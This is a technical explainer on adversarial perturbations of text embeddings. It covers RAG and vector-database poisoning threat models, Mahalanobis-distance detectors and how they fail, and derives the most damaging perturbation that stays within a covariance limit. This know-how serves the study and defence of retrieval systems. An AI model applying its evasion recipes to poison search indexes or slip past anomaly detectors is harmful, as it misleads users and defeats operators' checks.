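# Adversarial perturbations of text embeddings under distributional constraints

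## What does it mean to perturb a text embedding?

A text embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a trained model called an encoder assigns to a piece of text. Training places texts with related meanings near one another, so a computer can compare two texts by doing arithmetic on their vectors. Search engines rank documents by comparing vectors, and classifiers use them to decide whether a comment is abusive or a review is favourable. Because both work from the vector alone, anyone who can shift it can change the result, even if the text changes only a little or not at all.

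Perturbing a text embedding means shifting its vector. If x is the original embedding and z the altered one, the perturbation is δ = z − x. It is adversarial when someone chooses δ to produce a wrong result. The attacker usually also needs z to pass for the embedding of ordinary text. Distributional constraints make this requirement precise by limiting z according to how embeddings of normal text are distributed in the space.

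### From text to vector

The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token in a table, and the layers of the network then mix these vectors, so "bank" ends up with a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

Encoders differ in how they turn many token vectors into one vector for the whole text. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, put a marker at the front of the text and used its final vector, which has 768 numbers. Many other encoders use mean pooling, which Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, define as the plain average of the token vectors. The more recent models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) put a marker at the end and use its last-layer vector, which has 1,024, 2,560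 or 4,096 numbers depending on the model's size.

### What search and classifiers do with the vector

Dense retrieval ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's embedding. Karpukhin and colleagues embedded about 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance. They then embedded each incoming question as a vector q and fetched the passages whose embeddings x had the largest dot product with it, qᵀx = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + …, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Embeddings can connect a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage that calls Sauron a "villain", because the encoder learns from its training data to put the two near each other. Keyword search struggles to make this connection.

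The dot product also grows with the length of the vectors. The length, or norm, is ‖x‖ = √(xᵀx), and dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ignores length. Most current encoders produce vectors of length 1. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) audited 29 models in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* and found that 28 do so. For such vectors ‖q − x‖² = 2 − 2qᵀx, so ranking by dot product, cosine or ordinary distance gives the same order, as Bouhsine (2026) proves in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. If a system ranks by dot product and does not enforce unit length, an attacker who can write vectors can multiply a document's score by ten just by making its vector ten times longer. A norm constraint, meaning a limit on ‖δ‖ or a rule that z must have length 1, prevents this.

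The size of the perturbation needed to reorder search results depends on how close their scores are. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) uses the gap between the best and second-best cosine scores. The two results can swap once a perturbation changes the difference between their scores by more than that gap. Suppose the scores are 0.82 and 0.80. Adding δ to the runner-up's embedding changes its dot product with the query q by qᵀδ, so a shift slightly longer than 0.02 in the direction of q puts it first. If the system rescales the altered vector to length 1, it undoes the part of the shift that only lengthened the vector, and the attacker needs a shift of about 0.034.

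Classification is simpler still. The usual classifier on top of an embedding is a linear readout: it computes wᵀx + b, where w is a vector of learned weights and b a learned offset, and assigns one label if the result is above zero and the other if it is below. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, follow the standard benchmark practice of fitting such a readout by logistic regression. Under a perturbation the score becomes

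wᵀ(x + δ) + b = wᵀx + b + wᵀδ,

so only the part of δ that lies along w matters, and the label flips when wᵀδ outweighs the original score.

### Three points of entry

What an attacker can do to the vector depends on where the attacker gets in.

The most widely available way to perturb an embedding is to edit or add text and let the victim's own encoder turn it into a vector. This matters most for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from documents that a search step fetches. *DenialRAG* (2026) gives examples that include Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages and company wikis, none of which requires access to the model or the search system. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) distinguishes black-box attackers, who know the target question and can add documents, from white-box attackers, who also have the embedding model. White-box attackers can choose words using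 the model's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. Both kinds of attacker can reach only vectors that the encoder produces from some text.

A second kind of attacker alters token vectors inside the model, between the lookup table and the final embedding. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) feed the network weighted averages of the lookup table's vectors. These averages correspond to no single word, but their weights can be adjusted smoothly. The attacker needs the model's parameters and control over how it runs, which is realistic for someone with a private copy of a model. Zhang and colleagues' encoders, for instance, are free to download. A hosted service that accepts only text does not allow this, so there the altered vectors can only be an intermediate step in a calculation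 that must end in real words. Mean pooling also dilutes such changes, since shifting one token's final vector by v in a text of n tokens moves the pooled embedding by v/n.

Finally, an attacker may write vectors directly into the database that the search engine consults. According to *TriShieldRAG*, FAISS, a widely used library for vector search, does not track who owns a document or restrict who may write one, so the surrounding system has to do this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe four situations in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* In the first three, the attacker has a full export of the stored vectors, a partial export, or neither, in which case they can run public questions through the same encoder to learn roughly where queries fall. All three require some way of inserting vectors into the target. The fourth does not, and it looks the most practical for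 an outsider. People publish datasets with precomputed embeddings and others download them without checking, so an attacker can upload a doctored copy.

Direct writing also means that a stored vector may no longer represent its text. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes an attack that changes a document's stored vector but not its approved text, so a reviewer who reads the text finds nothing wrong. An earlier proposal, VectorPin, signs each vector together with its text and the name of the encoder. This exposes later tampering but does not protect against a dishonest signer.

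### Why a pixel limit does not carry over

The practice of limiting perturbations comes from research on images. An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values, and researchers typically let the attacker change each pixel by at most, say, 8 steps on a scale of 256, or change the whole grid by at most a set Euclidean distance. Any grid of legal values is an image, and if the limit is tight, a person sees the same picture. A single limit is therefore enough to keep the altered input both valid and unchanged in meaning to a human.

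Neither guarantee holds for text, for reasons Guo and colleagues give. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word by one per cent. Counting edits does not help much either, since inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow a finite, though enormous, number of texts, and hence a finite number of embeddings. The embedding space is continuous, so almost no point near x is the embedding of any text. An attacker who works through text has to find a sentence whose embedding lies near the chosen vector, which is a separate search problem.

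An attacker who writes directly to the database can store a vector that doesn't match any sentence. People can't tell whether a list of 768 numbers looks natural, so human perception can't set the limit on the perturbation. A statistical test has to set it instead, which requires a description of what normal embeddings are like.

### Distance in units of the data's own spread

The simplest useful description of how embeddings of normal text are distributed is their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The mean is the average embedding over a large sample of normal text, and the covariance matrix is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over the embeddings x in the same sample. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of each coordinate, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

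An example with two coordinates shows why both parts matter. The mean is (0, 0), each coordinate has variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The two coordinates therefore tend to rise and fall together, and the normal points form a long ellipse along the rising diagonal, with a standard deviation of 3 along it and 1 across it. Point A is at (3, 3) and point B is at (3, −3).

| | A = (3, 3) | B = (3, −3) |
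|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance from the mean | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Spread of the data in that direction | 3 | 1 |
| Distance in units of that spread | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Share of normal points farther out, if the cloud is bell-shaped | 37% | about 1 in 8,000 |

A and B are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but A lies among the data and B is an outlier. B is rare because of how its coordinates combine. Checking each coordinate separately would miss this, because a value of 3 or −3 is only 1.34 standard deviations from zero.

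The third row of the table is the Mahalanobis distance. Between any two points x and z it is

√((z − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − x)),

and it amounts to splitting the difference z − x along the axes of the ellipse and dividing each part by the data's standard deviation on that axis. It has two uses that are easy to confuse. Measured from x to z, it gives the size of the perturbation itself, and a covariance constraint, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε, confines δ to an ellipsoid around the original embedding. Measured from μ to z, it tells a defender how unusual the altered embedding is as a whole. An unusual but honest text may already lie far from μ before anyone touches it, so a small value of the first distance does not imply a small value of the second. What value should raise an alarm is a matter of calibration.

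Whitening turns the ellipse into a circle. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts by subtracting the mean and decomposing the covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the axes of the ellipse and Λ holds the variances along them. Multiplying the centered data by UΛ^(−1/2) then rotates it onto those axes and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, A moves to (1.41, 0) and B to (0, 4.24). The covariance is now the identity matrix, and ordinary distance in the new coordinates equals Mahalanobis distance in the old ones.

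### How uneven real embeddings are

Real embeddings are anisotropic, meaning they concentrate in a few directions. If they spread evenly in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity, the ellipsoid would be a ball, and a covariance constraint would add nothing to a limit on length. Anisotropy comes in two forms.

One is a shared offset, meaning that a model's embeddings have a nonzero mean. Ren and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 models and found mean vectors with lengths from 0.19 to 0.86. For unit vectors, the squared length of the mean is the average cosine between two randomly chosen texts, so two unrelated sentences have an average cosine of about 0.04 on the model with the smallest offset and about 0.74 on the model with the largest. The researchers chose to include models with large offsets, so their panel is weak evidence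 of how common the extreme cases are. Language models not trained to produce embeddings can have even higher average cosines. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports an average of 0.997 between randomly sampled GPT-2 vectors, and whitening brought the average close to zero for all seven models in the study.

The other form is unequal spread around the mean, which Σ captures because computing it removes the offset first. The two forms can point in different directions. In three of five models that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the offset was nearly perpendicular to the direction of greatest spread. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured the unevenness with IsoScore, which compares the normalised covariance matrix with the identity and runs from 0 (a few directions hold all the variance) to 1 (perfectly even). The small E5 encoder scored 0.44 on text marked as a query. The much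 larger gte-Qwen2 scored 0.08 with instructions for search and only 0.005 with instructions for classification. A model's covariance matrix can thus change considerably with the instruction, so a Σ estimated under one instruction may poorly describe embeddings produced under another.

When Ren and colleagues applied full whitening to five encoders, benchmark scores fell on every one, by 0.64 to 5.18 percentage points, apparently because some of the unevenness that whitening removes carries useful structure. Operators therefore have a good reason to keep ranking and classifying in the original coordinates, even if their detectors use whitened ones. An attacker can exploit this mismatch by moving a vector along a direction in which normal embeddings vary widely. The vector can move a long way as the search engine measures it while its Mahalanobis distance barely grows. The move also changes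 the result if the query vector q or the classifier's weights w have a large component in that direction.

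## When does an altered embedding still look normal?

An altered embedding z is statistically plausible when a stated test cannot distinguish it from the embeddings of normal text. Plausibility therefore depends on the test, and the tests in use accept very different embeddings. Some compare z with the original embedding x, while others compare it only with the corpus as a whole.

### What each constraint permits

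Restricting the altered embedding to a ball around the original, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, limits the length of the perturbation but not its direction. For vectors of length 1, this is the same as requiring a cosine of at least 1 − ε²/2 between x and z, so a radius of 0.2 keeps the cosine at 0.98 or higher. Because embeddings are anisotropic, a short step in a direction where they hardly vary can reach a region that contains no text embeddings. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) shows that, for Gaussian data, a step of a given length from the mean lowers the probability density most along the direction of least variance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a Gaussian model to attribute a classifier's vulnerability to a mismatch between the Euclidean distance that limits the attacker and the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the data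 vary in each direction.

Requiring ‖z‖ = 1 fixes the embedding's length but not its direction. Even −x, the opposite of the original embedding x, meets this requirement, so a second constraint is necessary.

If the perturbation δ must stay within the ellipsoid δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε² around the original embedding, the attacker can move up to ε√λ along an axis where normal embeddings have variance λ. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) write the general constraint as ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω sets how heavily a change in each direction counts toward the limit ε. The identity matrix gives the ball, and any Ω with ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹ gives the ellipsoid.

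The choice of data used to estimate Σ also matters. Erdemir and colleagues trained malware detectors on perturbed examples, estimating Σ either from all the training files or only from the harmless ones, the class a malware author wants the detector to assign. They then attacked the detectors with modified malware. For most perturbation sizes, the harmless-only version came closest to matching a detector for which an expert had listed the features that attackers can change. They used file features rather than text embeddings, but the same choice arises for text. An attacker who wants an abusive comment to pass as friendly would do better to use the covariance of friendly comments.

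A limit on the distance from the corpus mean, (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) ≤ τ, drops x altogether. It forbids outliers, including honest ones, and permits an attacker to replace x with the embedding of a text about something else entirely. Where the data have labelled classes, a common version takes the smallest distance to any class mean,

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_c),

with Σ pooled from how far embeddings lie from their own class's mean. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, use this score to spot images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. Under this rule z passes if it lies near any class mean. An attacker who moves an embedding into the middle of the wrong class has made it look perfectly normal.

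The two-coordinate example with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4 shows how far these rules disagree. The mean is (0, 0) and the original embedding is x = (3, 3).

| Altered embedding z | Length of δ | Mahalanobis length of δ | Mahalanobis distance of z from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| (6, 6) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (0, 0) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (−3, −3) | 8.49 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

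A ball of radius 2 allows only (4, 2). An ellipsoid of radius 1.5 allows (4, 2), (6, 6) and (0, 0). A limit of 1.5 on the distance from the mean allows (0, 0) and (−3, −3), which is on the opposite side of the cloud from x.

If the perturbation δ has Mahalanobis length at most ε, then by the triangle inequality, the Mahalanobis distance of z from the mean is at most that of x plus ε. Erdemir and colleagues prove that a tighter ellipsoid corresponds to a higher Gaussian density, but their Gaussian has mean zero and their bound applies to δ alone, so the theorem doesn't address the case where x was already unusual.

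### One formula with three uses

Papers on adversarial attacks use Mahalanobis distance for nearly opposite purposes, which makes their results easy to misread. Erdemir and colleagues use it to limit the attack, treating a small distance as a sign that the perturbation is realistic.

In *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Jin and colleagues maximise the Mahalanobis distance between an altered embedding z and the original x. They want the model's output given z to differ as much as possible from its output given x, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions. They approximate this divergence as ½(z − x)ᵀF(z − x), where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. They then set F = Σ⁻¹ and maximise the expression subject to ‖z‖ = 1. Without this constraint the problem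 would have no solution, because the attacker could always increase the distance by lengthening z. *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, derives the link between divergence and distance for Gaussian outputs. Both papers treat a large distance as a sign of damage, and their objectives include nothing that keeps z close to normal text.

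The third use is as a detector's score. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian for each class to the vectors that a text classifier computes just before its final decision, and flags texts to which the Gaussian gives a low likelihood. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same kind of score among several for models that embed images and text together, measuring distance from the mean of clean embeddings.

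Success in one of these uses is weak evidence of success in the others. Maximising the altered embedding's distance from x may make the attack easier to detect.

### How far from the mean is normal?

A distance only becomes a test once someone chooses a threshold. For Gaussian data there is an exact answer. Whitening turns a Gaussian embedding into d independent coordinates w₁, …, w_d, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is

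D² = w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d².

Each square averages 1 and has variance 2, so the sum averages d and has standard deviation √(2d). The sum follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. For d = 768, the average is 768, the standard deviation is about 39, and only 1% of normal embeddings have a sum above roughly 862.

The centroid, or mean, has a distance of 0, which is nearly 20 standard deviations below that of a typical embedding with 768 dimensions. In general the gap is √(d/2) standard deviations, or about 14 for an encoder with 384 dimensions and 39 for one with 3,072, the range that Lopez Fune gives for common encoders. The density is highest at the centre, but there is very little volume there, because the volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r to the power d − 1. This growth balances the fall in density at a radius of about √d, or 27.7 for 768 dimensions. Almost every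 embedding drawn from the Gaussian lies close to that radius.

A test with only an upper threshold misses this completely. It gives the centroid the best possible score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, criticised earlier detectors for checking only whether the density was too low. They had a striking case from images: a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that includes frogs, horses and ships, gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs. Their test instead compares −log p(z) with its average H over the training data and flags z when

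|−log p(z) − H| > threshold.

For a Gaussian, this is the same as flagging D² when it is too far above or below d. In 768 dimensions, with a 1% false-alarm rate split evenly between the two sides, the test accepts D² from about 671 to 873.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues still use a one-sided test, which flags an embedding only when its distance is above a threshold, as do Müller and Hein. Such tests miss embeddings with unusually small distances. This matters in practice because Li and colleagues attack vector databases by placing malicious vectors at the centroid of the stored data.

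Müller and Hein describe a milder form of the problem in image classifiers. Plain images, such as all-black or single-colour ones, tend to produce short vectors, which got small Mahalanobis distances, so the detector did not flag them. On one classifier, it failed 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images. When the researchers rescaled every vector to length 1 before computing means, covariance and distances, it failed none.

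A database that enforces unit length rules out short vectors, but not the centroid rescaled to length 1, μ/‖μ‖. For unit vectors the variances along all axes add up to 1 − ‖μ‖². If the variance along μ is about average, the rescaled centroid has

D² = d(1 − ‖μ‖)/(1 + ‖μ‖).

The mean embeddings that Ren and colleagues measured had lengths from 0.19 to 0.86. In 768 dimensions, these two lengths would give squared distances of about 523 and 58, respectively. A two-sided Gaussian test would flag both, but a one-sided test would pass both. These distances are calculated by assuming equal variance in every direction, and the variance along μ in a given encoder could be well above or below average.

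A two-sided test can also miss a large change along a single axis, because it measures only the total distance. If an attacker moves an embedding by six standard deviations along one axis, a check on that axis alone would usually catch it. But the move adds only 36 on average to D², less than one standard deviation of its normal spread. An attacker could even start at the centroid, move 27.7 standard deviations in one direction and end up at the typical distance.

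### Real embeddings are not Gaussian

The chi-square thresholds can be badly wrong for real embeddings. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) tested them on 5,000 image captions embedded with CLIP, a model that places images and their captions in a shared space. A threshold that should flag 1% of normal captions flagged 33%, and one that should flag 0.1% flagged 29%.

The problem had stayed hidden because each whitened coordinate, taken alone, looks close to a bell curve, and the average of D² is almost exactly d. Ahnouch and Elaachak show that neither is good evidence about the joint distribution. Averages of many quantities tend towards a bell curve whatever their joint distribution. And if the distances are computed on the same sample that supplied the mean and covariance, the average of D² equals d for any data.

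The whitened coordinates of CLIP embeddings are not independent. In a Gaussian, large and small values among the 768 squared coordinates offset each other, so their sum, D², varies little. In the CLIP embeddings, the many low-variance coordinates of a given caption tend to be large together or small together, so their fluctuations don't average out. For captions, the part of D² that comes from these low-variance directions had about 74 times the variance it would have in Gaussian data with the same covariance. This part makes up most of D² because whitening gives every direction equal weight. The 67 leading directions carried 69% of the captions' variation before whitening but only 9% of D² after it. A large Mahalanobis distance therefore mostly reflects movement in directions along which caption embeddings vary little.

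The centroid still looks abnormal, but less so than a Gaussian model predicts. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that CLIP's caption embeddings form a shell around their mean, with none near the mean. In their whitened 512-dimensional data, the average distance from the mean was 22.1 with a standard deviation of about 4.6, against about 0.7 for a Gaussian. The centroid is therefore nearly 5 standard deviations below the average distance, compared with about 32 under the Gaussian model. A defender who wants few false alarms has to set the lower threshold on distance much closer to zero, which gives an attacker more room near the centre.

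Rescaling to length 1 is only a partial remedy. Müller and Hein found that it brought image features closer to a Gaussian and reduced detection errors on most of the 44 classifiers they tried. But when Ahnouch and Elaachak rescaled image embeddings before whitening, the scores of normal images hardly changed and the shared volume setting remained. So the unit norm of text embeddings is no reason to trust the chi-square table.

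In practice, the defender can fix this by replacing the table with a threshold computed from data. This means computing D² for normal embeddings that were not used to estimate μ and Σ, and setting the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of those values. A version of this method by Ahnouch and Elaachak, which estimates the one-dimensional distribution of distances from the data, reduced the false-alarm rate for captions from 33% to 1.1%. For a two-sided test, the defender also sets a threshold at a low percentile.

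The calibration set has to resemble the data the detector will see. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that the excess spread varied about nine times as much between six image collections as within them. Their text evidence comes from short captions and an image-text model, so the exact error rates may not carry over to search encoders. Yoo and colleagues also saw thicker-than-Gaussian tails in BERT, a widely used language model, on text classification. They set the false-alarm rate directly, at 10%, instead of using the table. That rate works for comparing detectors, but it would flag 100,000 documents in a collection of a million unaltered ones.

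### Estimating the covariance matrix

A defender does not know the true Σ and estimates it by S, the covariance matrix of n sample embeddings. Once centred, n embeddings span at most n − 1 dimensions, so with 500 samples of 768 numbers each, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 269 independent directions. S is then singular (it has no inverse), so the Mahalanobis distance, which uses that inverse, is undefined.

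With more samples than dimensions, S is no longer singular, but it still has large errors. Its smallest eigenvalues, the variances along its narrowest axes, tend to be too small, and the distance divides by them. Yoo and colleagues found smallest eigenvalues of around 10⁻¹² for the 768-dimensional vectors of BERT and the related model RoBERTa. The standard deviation along such an axis is 10⁻⁶, so a shift of 0.0001 is 100 standard deviations, and rounding errors can determine whether the detector raises an alarm. Yoo and colleagues avoided this by first reducing the vectors to fewer dimensions.

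The error also inflates distances overall. *A shrinkage estimation for large dimensional precision matrices using random matrix theory* (2012) describes a known correction that multiplies S⁻¹ by 1 − d/n. For 5,000 samples and 768 dimensions, the factor is about 0.85. Without the correction, new embeddings from a perfectly Gaussian population would have an average D² of about 907, above the 862 that only 1% should exceed. The embeddings used to compute S would still average about 768, so a defender who calibrated on them would not see the problem until new embeddings triggered false alarms.

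The usual repair is shrinkage, which mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI, with m = tr(S)/d.

Here tr(S) is the sum of the variances, so m is the average variance, and the weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, note that this shrinkage keeps the axes of the ellipsoid fixed and moves each eigenvalue λ towards the average, to (1 − ρ)λ + ρm. No eigenvalue can then be smaller than ρm, so the inverse exists. In the two-coordinate example, ρ = 0.1 changes the variances along the axes from 9 and 1 to 8.6 and 1.4, and the distance of the outlier at (3, −3) from the mean falls from 4.24 to 3.59.

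The choice of ρ is a compromise. As *Covariance Estimation* (2012) puts the trade-off, S is right on average but unstable when samples are few, while a matrix such as the identity is stable but may be badly wrong. *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the weight that Ledoit and Wolf derived in 2004,

ρ = b²/(a² + b²),

where b² is the expected squared error of S and a² is the squared difference between the true Σ and mI. Neither is known, so the method estimates both from the sample. Few samples make b² large, which pushes ρ towards 1 and turns the ellipsoid into something close to a ball. Strong anisotropy makes a² large and keeps more of the ellipsoid's shape.

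This weight minimises the error in Σ, but a Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ, where the small eigenvalues matter most. The same ρ may therefore not be best for the distance. Ledoit and Wolf's later nonlinear method adjusts each eigenvalue separately and can estimate Σ considerably better.

Shrinkage enlarges the small variances, which also lowers the average D² of normal embeddings below d, so the chi-square table would be wrong even for perfectly Gaussian data. The percentile method still works if the defender computes the percentiles with the shrunken matrix. Shrinkage also gives the attacker some room to alter embeddings. With 500 samples, it assigns the same variance ρm to all 269 directions in which the sample did not vary, and real text embeddings may never vary in some of those directions.

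## Which perturbation does the most damage within a covariance limit?

The attacker wants the point that changes the result most within the ellipsoid that a covariance limit allows. Dense retrieval and linear classifiers both compute linear scores, so this point can be found exactly with algebra. The derivation assumes that the attacker knows Σ and can place the vector anywhere, which in practice requires write access to the database.

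### Shifting a linear score

Write the score as wᵀx, where w is the query vector in search and the weight vector in classification, with its sign reversed if the attacker wants a lower score. A perturbation adds wᵀδ, so the attacker's problem is to

maximise wᵀδ subject to δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε².

Whitening makes this easy. Let Σ^(1/2) be the matrix with the same axes as Σ but with standard deviations in place of variances, and write δ = Σ^(1/2)u. The constraint becomes uᵀu ≤ ε², which is an ordinary ball, and the score change becomes (Σ^(1/2)w)ᵀu. A dot product with a fixed vector is largest when the other vector is parallel to it and as long as the limit allows. So u must have length ε and point along Σ^(1/2)w, a vector whose own length is √(wᵀΣw). Multiplying u by Σ^(1/2) gives the worst perturbation:

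δ* = εΣw / √(wᵀΣw), with gain wᵀδ* = ε√(wᵀΣw).

Under an ordinary limit ‖δ‖ ≤ r, the same argument without the whitening step gives δ = rw/‖w‖, with gain r‖w‖. The covariance limit therefore changes the direction of the attack from w to Σw, which gives more weight to directions where normal embeddings vary a lot and less to those where they vary little.

If two coordinates have variances 1 and 0.04 and zero covariance, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 1, then Σw = (0.6, 0.032) and √(wᵀΣw) ≈ 0.62.

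| Perturbation | δ | Length | Mahalanobis length | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best within the ellipsoid | (0.966, 0.052) | 0.97 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Parallel to w, equally long | (0.581, 0.774) | 0.97 | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| Parallel to w, shortened to fit | (0.148, 0.198) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The classifier gives more weight to the second coordinate, but the most damaging perturbation barely changes it because normal embeddings vary little there. An attacker who moves along w and shortens the step to stay within the ellipsoid changes the score by 0.25, 40% of the maximum allowed.

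Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, prove a more general version for an attacker who paraphrases a sentence. One embedding model measures how far the paraphrase is from the original, and a classifier built on another model produces the score. They describe small paraphrases by smooth coordinates u, limited by uᵀBu ≤ η², and the matrix J describes how the classifier's embedding changes with u. The best direction is B⁻¹Jᵀw and the gain is η√(wᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀw). Setting J = I and B = Σ⁻¹ recovers the formula for δ*. Their result is exact only for a linear approximation, whose error grows roughly as η². An attacker who sets the embedding vector directly doesn't need the approximation, because the score is linear in the embedding.

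### What ε buys

The quantity √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the score over normal embeddings. A covariance limit of ε therefore lets the attacker move any linear score by up to ε of its standard deviations, regardless of the number of dimensions.

If a classifier's threshold is in the middle of a bell-shaped distribution of scores, ε = 1 is enough to flip 68% of normal texts and ε = 2 is enough to flip 95%. Good classifiers usually separate their classes better than that, but the separation may not help if the defender estimates Σ from all the text. Suppose two equally common classes have average scores 3 within-class standard deviations on either side of the threshold, so the classifier errs on about 1 text in 740. The standard deviation of the score over both classes is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 times the within-class value, because the gap between the classes adds to the spread. A typical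 text then flips at ε = 3/3.16 = 0.95. If the defender estimates Σ within one class instead, the attacker needs ε = 3 to flip a typical text.

Small perturbations are also enough to change search scores. If an encoder produces unit-length vectors of 768 numbers and the mean embedding has length 0.5, the variances add up to 0.75, so the standard deviation along an average axis is about 0.031. Raising a document's score by 0.02 then takes ε ≈ 0.64 if the query's scores have that standard deviation, and ε ≈ 0.2 if their variance is ten times larger. For comparison, a typical embedding lies 27.7 from the mean in the same units.

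The attacker also has an easier estimation problem than the defender, who has to invert an estimate of Σ. The attacker needs only Σw, which is the average of (x − μ) over normal embeddings, each weighted by how far its score lies above or below average. The attacker can estimate this by embedding a sample of ordinary texts, scoring them and taking the weighted average. This works even when the sample is too small for the estimated covariance matrix to be invertible, and the result stays within the directions in which the sample varied. If the defender uses a shrunken covariance matrix, the best direction becomes a mixture of Σw and w, which is slightly less natural and slightly more effective.

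For Gaussian data, δ* is also the average difference between embeddings whose scores differ by the attacker's gain. The worst perturbation therefore matches the average change in ordinary text embeddings as their score rises, which makes it hard to detect from its direction alone.

### Keeping the vector at length 1

Many databases store only unit vectors. The altered vector x + δ has length 1 if 2xᵀδ + ‖δ‖² = 0. For a short perturbation the squared term is negligible, so the condition reduces to xᵀδ = 0, and the perturbation must be perpendicular to x.

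At the maximum, w must be a combination of the directions in which the two constraints push back:

w = αΣ⁻¹δ + νx, and so δ = (1/α)Σ(w − νx).

The condition xᵀδ = 0 fixes ν = xᵀΣw / xᵀΣx, and α sets the length so that δ reaches the edge of the ellipsoid. The gain is

ε√(wᵀΣw) · √(1 − c²),

where c is the correlation, over normal embeddings y, between the score wᵀy and the similarity xᵀy. A correlation of 0.6 costs the attacker 20% of the gain. If x already points almost the same way as the query, c is close to 1 and little gain remains.

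The formula gives a result close to the exact answer in the earlier search example, in which a runner-up with a cosine of 0.80 needed 0.02 more. With equal variance in every direction, c is 0.80, so the gain per unit of length is 0.6 and the required shift is 0.033. The exact answer on the sphere is 0.034. The approximation worsens with longer steps: a perturbation of length 0.1 along the tangent makes the vector 0.5% too long, and one of length 0.5 makes it 12% too long. Rescaling corrects the length but moves the vector away from the calculated optimum and can push it slightly outside the ellipsoid, so large steps need an iterative method.

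The same algebra handles any other linear condition. For example, an attacker might want to flip a classifier without changing the score under a trusted reference rule tᵀx, so that the text's true label stays the same. Replacing x by t in the formula for ν gives the best perturbation, and the gain falls to zero when w and t are parallel. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies such attacks under different limits on perturbation size and reaches a matching remedy, which is to align the learned weights with the true ones.

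### Moving the representation as far as possible

Some attackers want to displace whatever a later stage of the system computes, or several outputs at once, rather than one particular score. If a matrix M maps the embedding to those outputs, the squared displacement is ‖Mδ‖² = δᵀAδ with A = MᵀM. The attacker then maximises δᵀAδ within the same ellipsoid.

Setting the gradient of the objective equal to a multiple λ of the constraint's gradient gives

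Aδ = λΣ⁻¹δ.

The equation Aδ = λΣ⁻¹δ is a generalised eigenvalue problem, with Σ⁻¹ in place of the identity. Multiplying both sides by δᵀ gives δᵀAδ = λδᵀΣ⁻¹δ = λε² on the edge of the ellipsoid, so the attacker takes the solution with the largest λ. Multiplying by Σ instead gives ΣAδ = λδ, which avoids the inverse. The solutions come in pairs because δ and −δ cause equal displacement.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the later stage is 3 times as sensitive along the narrow axis as along the wide one. Under an ordinary norm limit, a perturbation along the narrow axis does more damage. Under the covariance limit with ε = 1, the attacker can move 1 unit along the wide axis but only 0.2 along the narrow one. The resulting displacements are 1 and 0.6, so the wide axis does more damage. The narrow axis does more damage under this limit only when the later stage is more than 5 times as sensitive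 along it.

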